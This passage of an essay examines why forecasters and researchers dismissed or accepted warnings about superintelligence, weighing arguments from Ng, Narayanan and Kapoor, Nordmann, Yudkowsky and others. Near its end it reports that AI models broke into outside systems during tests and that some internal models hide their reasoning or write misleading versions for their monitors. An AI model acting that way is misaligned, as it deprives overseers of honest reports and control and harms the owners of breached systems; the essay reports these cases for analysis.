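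Long-run forecasts also follow recent events closely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Changing a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but one that reverses direction within months is a poor basis for plans that take decades. The reasons behind a forecast can still hold after the date changes, and other people can examine them without waiting for the event. Etzioni did not ask for reasons in his poll, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute now collects and analyses its panellists' reasons along with their numbers.

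## Why most observers dismissed the warnings and a few did not

The people who warned about superintelligence were often familiar with the same machines as the people who dismissed the warnings. Wiener and Samuel drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of checkers program. McAllester and Andrew Ng sat on the same AAAI panel, and Russell answered the poll that Etzioni used to play down the danger. Expertise explains little of this disagreement, so the reasons each side gave matter more.

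Critics have mostly given five reasons for dismissing the warnings. Some bear on whether the warnings are true, while others concern the reputation of the idea and its supporters, or the other problems that compete for people's attention. Limited attention may be a good reason to fund other research, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

| Reason for dismissal | What it bears on | What else must hold before people can safely ignore the warnings |
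|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too far off | Truth (timing) | Preparation takes less time than remains |
| The idea belongs to science fiction | Reputation of the idea | The arguments for it fail on their merits |
| It distracts from present harms | Attention | Worrying about one really does crowd out the other |
| Its advocates are outsiders | Reputation of the people | Insiders know something that answers the arguments |
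| AI will spread slowly | Truth (effects) | Slow adoption also limits what an AI can do by itself |

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he didn't know how to work on anything so distant. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quotes his comparison with pollution on an overpopulated Mars. People might be dying of it hundreds of years from now, he said, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that we "haven't even landed on the planet yet". Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

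Ng was partly right about the lack of useful work. The mathematical research that Yudkowsky's institute proposed in 2010 has had little influence on how developers build today's models, and experiments such as Højmark and colleagues' require a capable model. But researchers still rely on early conceptual work, such as Wiener's point about badly stated purposes and Omohundro's point about the means that serve most goals.

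He gave less support for his view of how far off such AI was. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander (2015), who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes McAllester's recollection that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say human-level AI would arrive in between five and five hundred years. If every year in that range is equally likely, there is a 5% chance that it arrives within thirty years. If the probability is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500, the chance is 39%. Someone who has no idea of the date can't be confident that it is centuries away.

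The comparison with Mars also assumes plenty of warning. Cities there would fill up over generations, so people could start working on overcrowding when the first one became crowded. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about whether AI would give similar warning.

Alexander thought the two sides were closer than newspapers suggested, and the real disagreement was about when to start preparing. He pointed out that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the researchers Bostrom had surveyed did. Yann LeCun, whom journalists often quoted as a sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions.

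Ng's estimate of hundreds of years now looks much too confident. The 2026 expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, even under its strict definition.

### "Science fiction"

Believers did much to invite the "science fiction" label. Turing cited Butler's novel in his lecture, Good took the idea of a machine that refuses to design its successor from a short story, and Vinge wrote science fiction himself. Yudkowsky says that a story he was writing helped change his mind.

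The computer scientist Cal Newport revived the charge in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said online that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) replied that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or even whether one is possible. He thinks it would take many more technical innovations, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He calls the companies' hope that models will program better versions of themselves a "warmed-over" idea from the 1960s.

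His claim about missing innovations is a serious argument, similar to the one Shannon made in 1963, and it may be right about language models. But it has nothing to do with fairy tales, and the age of Good's idea is not evidence against that idea. In the 1960s no machine could do any AI research, whereas OpenAI's agents now complete some of the company's shorter research tasks without help. The evidence on how far this will go is still mixed, as Epoch AI's tests showed.

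The label is a useful warning that vivid stories can seem more probable than they are. A film in which robots rebel in a particular year, for a particular reason, is much less probable than the general claim that people might lose control of AI. But this also means that finding the film absurd is no reason to reject the general claim.

### Attention to present harms

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most careful case that speculation wastes attention. In *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he objected to arguments that start with "if this technology becomes possible" and then treat its consequences as problems that need an answer now. People forget the "if" and devote their limited moral concern to a future that may never come.

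A chain of conditions does become less likely with each added condition. If each of the four links in Bostrom's argument has a 50% chance of holding, given the links before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 6%. Anyone who presents the conclusion as certain is making the mistake Nordmann describes. His point is a reason to state the odds, but the subject still deserves attention because a 6% chance of the end of humanity is a very large risk.

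Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, also attacked the singularity directly, doubting that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thought his own lifetime had brought far less. He gave a good example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer directly from the brain, and in 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020, but they ignored how much concentration each bit required. This is a fair criticism of forecasts from trends, but it doesn't apply to Good's argument, which doesn't rely on a trend.

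Nordmann wanted societies to debate the problems of the "here and now" instead. Ng later similarly said that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017).

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern in every group. This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in ordinary readers' minds. The experiments did not measure whether they compete for legislators' time or research budgets, which are more limited than worry.

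The complaint is still common. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns take over the public debate about AI at least once a year. He thinks utopian hype and panic about rogue machines both rest on misleading metaphors, which misdirect concern and hinder good law. He could be right about the public debate whether or not the machines are dangerous.

### Outsiders and insiders

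In 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contrasted Ng, who "builds artificial intelligence systems for a living", with Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who did not know the technology closely. Ng told the interviewer he saw no realistic path from the systems he worked on to the ones Musk and Hawking feared.

Alexander describes how this demand for authority changed. When he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk expressed concern, people said that no real expert in AI shared their concern. He answered with a list of ten living researchers, including Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He also added Turing and Good.

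His list disproves the claim that no expert took the matter seriously, but it doesn't show how common the view was. The people on it also did not all think alike. He included anyone who expected either a singularity fairly soon or an extreme risk, so Moravec is on the list even though he welcomed the prospect. The account of shifting demands is one participant's memory, supported by a few articles. The demands may have come from different people, in which case nobody changed position. No study seems to have followed the same critics over time.

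In the comments on the post, one reader compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, because people who are hopeful about an idea are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that anyone who rejected the insiders as biased and the outsiders as ignorant had "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, each for its own reason. That is possible, but then all anyone can do is examine the arguments.

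Insiders know more about what current systems can do, so Ng's doubts about a path from the methods of 2015 deserved weight. But nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. Many insiders also hadn't encountered the main arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This weakens the assumption that experts had considered the case and rejected it. It doesn't prove that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about them. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

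In any case the reason never fitted the history well. Turing, Wiener and Good were all insiders by the standards of their time.

### AI as a normal technology

The strongest of the five reasons comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It divides the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model removes few of these limits.

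In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) support this with figures on use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Their view doesn't depend on AI's technical progress stalling, so whether a new model disappoints or impresses should not decide whether people accept it.

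They also reject the idea of superintelligence, which they consider incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. In their view, human ability lies largely in our tools, which will include AI. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

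The argument from slow adoption works well for jobs and economic growth, but less well for loss of control. A hospital has to change its procedures, insurance and training before it gains much from a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face to unreleased models. No customer had to adopt those models before they could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with internet access is a kind of deployment, and that better controls would have prevented the harm. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that society will have decades to adapt before the risks arrive.

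They have also changed how they treat recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay hardly mentions it, because they thought outside bottlenecks would still limit a system that could redesign itself. In a note to the later guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that their framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through self-improvement. He now said people should take self-improvement seriously.

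A few months later, Narayanan argued in a short post that the automation of research at AI companies had not reached that point, because handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify, and he calls this human bottleneck a good thing because it keeps people in control. He suggests that regulators focus on self-improvement that runs without people, which someone who believed Good's argument could also support.

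The philosopher Dan Williams shares much of this scepticism but thinks it has limits. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the claim that the world will be completely transformed within a few years is certainly extraordinary. But he concludes that the best objections would show only that believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

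### Psychological and political explanations

Believers have often tried to explain why others did not listen. Yudkowsky (2006) drew on decades of psychological experiments to do so in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft of a chapter published in 2008. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Many refuse to buy flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and researchers have suggested that people prepare for nothing worse than the worst flood they remember. Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because they have no past example to recall.

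Yudkowsky also described the conjunction fallacy, in which adding details to a story makes it seem more probable, although they can only make it less so. In one experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, which included that flight. He thought detailed reassurances could mislead in the same way. If our safety depends on five independent things all going right, and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five do is 59%.

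None of these experiments was about AI, and the same biases can produce too much fear as well as too little. Most people have seen films about hostile robots, so examples of a machine uprising come to mind easily. A detailed account of how an AI takes over may persuade people for the same reason that the flight home seemed worth insuring. We therefore can't use these biases to determine which side is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether they cause people to dismiss superintelligence.

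Hindsight bias affects anyone who compares these cases today. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a lawsuit over a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% thought it should have taken precautions, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference. Similarly, readers in 2026 know how far AI has come, so Turing and Good will seem more obviously right to them, and the critics more foolish, than they could have seemed at the time.

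The risk researcher Seth Baum offered a political explanation in 2018. He feared that AI companies might use doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies had protected their profits by spreading doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change. Baum also saw a less familiar motive, protecting the field's reputation. Extravagant promises had hurt AI before, and after a critical report in 1973 the British government's research council sharply cut funding for AI research. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades".

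Baum found only hints that this was happening. Most of the sceptics he examined seemed to be arguing honestly, and only two of the 45 AGI projects in a survey he cites were dismissive of the risks. Since then, some of the companies with the most to lose have warned of the danger themselves. Baum had allowed for this, noting that a company might express concern to look responsible and escape regulation. Self-interest is hard to test as an explanation because it fits both silence and warnings, and a critic with a bad motive may still be right.

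The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to studying the disagreement directly, in an experiment published in 2024. It brought together 22 people, mostly superforecasters on the sceptical side and AI specialists on the concerned side, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics gave a median chance of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group gave 20%. Neither side changed its estimate much. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

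The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were far closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. This suggests that most of them disagreed about how quickly the world can change, as Williams also thinks, and that ignorance of each other's arguments mattered less. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the result may not hold for critics in general.

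### The believers' motives

People who believe the warnings also have motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. This story makes their products seem powerful and supports their claim to be in charge. Organisations that study the risk depend on donors who believe in it, just as AI laboratories depend on investors who believe in AI.

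Selection also affects these groups. People join an AI safety organisation because they already think the danger is serious, so agreement among its staff is weak evidence that they are right. The early circle was small, and its members influenced one another. Good had talked with Turing, Bostrom drew on Vinge, Moravec and Yudkowsky, and Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky. If ten members of such a circle agree, they may all be repeating the same argument. Even for his list of independent experts, Alexander had help from people at Yudkowsky's institute and at the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned about AI, as he says at the end of the post.

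Nordmann suggested another group effect. Large projects combine so many specialities that each expert has to trust what the others say about their own fields. An electronics engineer who would challenge an extravagant claim about chips may accept one about the brain from a colleague, partly because everybody wants the project to succeed.

Suspicion of motives explains some dismissals better than others. Turing and Wiener were not selling anything that depended on people fearing machines. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Sinha. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the warning, but only weak evidence that it is correct.

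### What the believers had in common

Those who took superintelligence seriously usually started from what machines could do in principle. Turing asked what follows if a computer can imitate a brain, and Good asked what a machine better than us at everything could design. Skeptics such as Ng and the 2009 panel started from the systems they knew and asked where those were leading.

People who reasoned from existing systems were often right about the next few years, and they would have lost less money than anyone who followed Good's guess of 1978. But they couldn't use those systems to foresee a change in method. People who reasoned from what was possible could identify the problem of control long before there was a machine to control, but their reasoning gave no dates, and they mostly went wrong when they supplied dates anyway.

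They also gave weight to small chances of enormous losses. Bostrom thought superhuman AI by 2033 was less likely than not, but still worth preparing for. On this reasoning, even a confident sceptic should want some research. Horvitz, who had set up the sceptical 2009 panel, later told the American radio network NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort" even if the chance was low.

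One of Alexander's readers objected that this resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had named. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always name a number so large that paying seems worthwhile, so something must be wrong with the calculation. The objection is strong against anyone who relies on a chance of one in a trillion, but it has little force when the chance is 1% or 5%, since people routinely insure against less likely events. Most of the dispute is then about whether the chance is really that high.

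Neither Turing nor Good believed that preparation would take decades, and Good expected the machine to tell us how to control it. Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom and Russell later made the need for decades of preparation central to their arguments. This separated them most clearly from researchers who agreed that there was a danger but thought work on it could wait, as a majority of those in Grace's 2016 survey did.

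The few who took the prospect seriously disagreed on almost everything else, including what would happen and what to do about it. Moravec saw intelligent machines as our rightful heirs, and McAllester wanted to help start the chain reaction. Hanson expected rapid growth without a single winner. Vinge put his hopes in people working closely with computers. Good and Yudkowsky both wanted a superintelligence soon at first, but later came to fear one.

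### From a fringe view to public statements

The view became respectable in steps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

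The sentence proposed no specific action, which helps explain why people who were building AI as fast as they could were able to sign it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with former military leaders, religious figures and politicians from both major American parties, but the heads of the three companies did not. The number of signatories later passed 100,000.

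By November 2026 the worry had spread further inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models have not reached superintelligence, but the sources say they have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor it. Some insiders think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

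OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. The report shows that some people who have seen the models are seriously concerned, but not how common that concern is. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do.

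Several of these changes could reflect new evidence, or people could have felt freer to say what they already thought. Russell wrote, in a passage Alexander quotes, that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue seriously.

Grace's surveys help to separate the effect of new evidence from that of social permission. Researchers' forecasts shifted to much earlier dates around the time ChatGPT appeared, so evidence clearly changed opinions about timing. But the typical researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same while public warnings of extinction multiplied, so the increase in warnings was probably due more to social permission than to evidence.

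Taking the warnings seriously may have become acceptable because evidence changed the minds of respected scientists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. When a scientist of his standing says this in public, others can agree with little risk to their reputation, even if they have seen nothing new themselves. No study has measured how many people changed their minds this way.

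The forecasting record has also strengthened the believers' case. Dan Williams points out that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it happened in July 2025. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" forecast, wrote a scenario of AI progress up to 2026 that has held up well. A fair count would also include the believers' failures. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that Kokotajlo was remarkably accurate about the technology, but add that he has conceded being mostly wrong about its effects on society.

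Warnings in 2026 seem to rest more on evidence. Earlier ones rested on arguments about machines that nobody had built, while the employees in Mills's report describe the behaviour of models they have tested. Outsiders can examine the published incidents and experiments themselves, but they have to rely on anonymous staff and the companies for information about the unreleased models.
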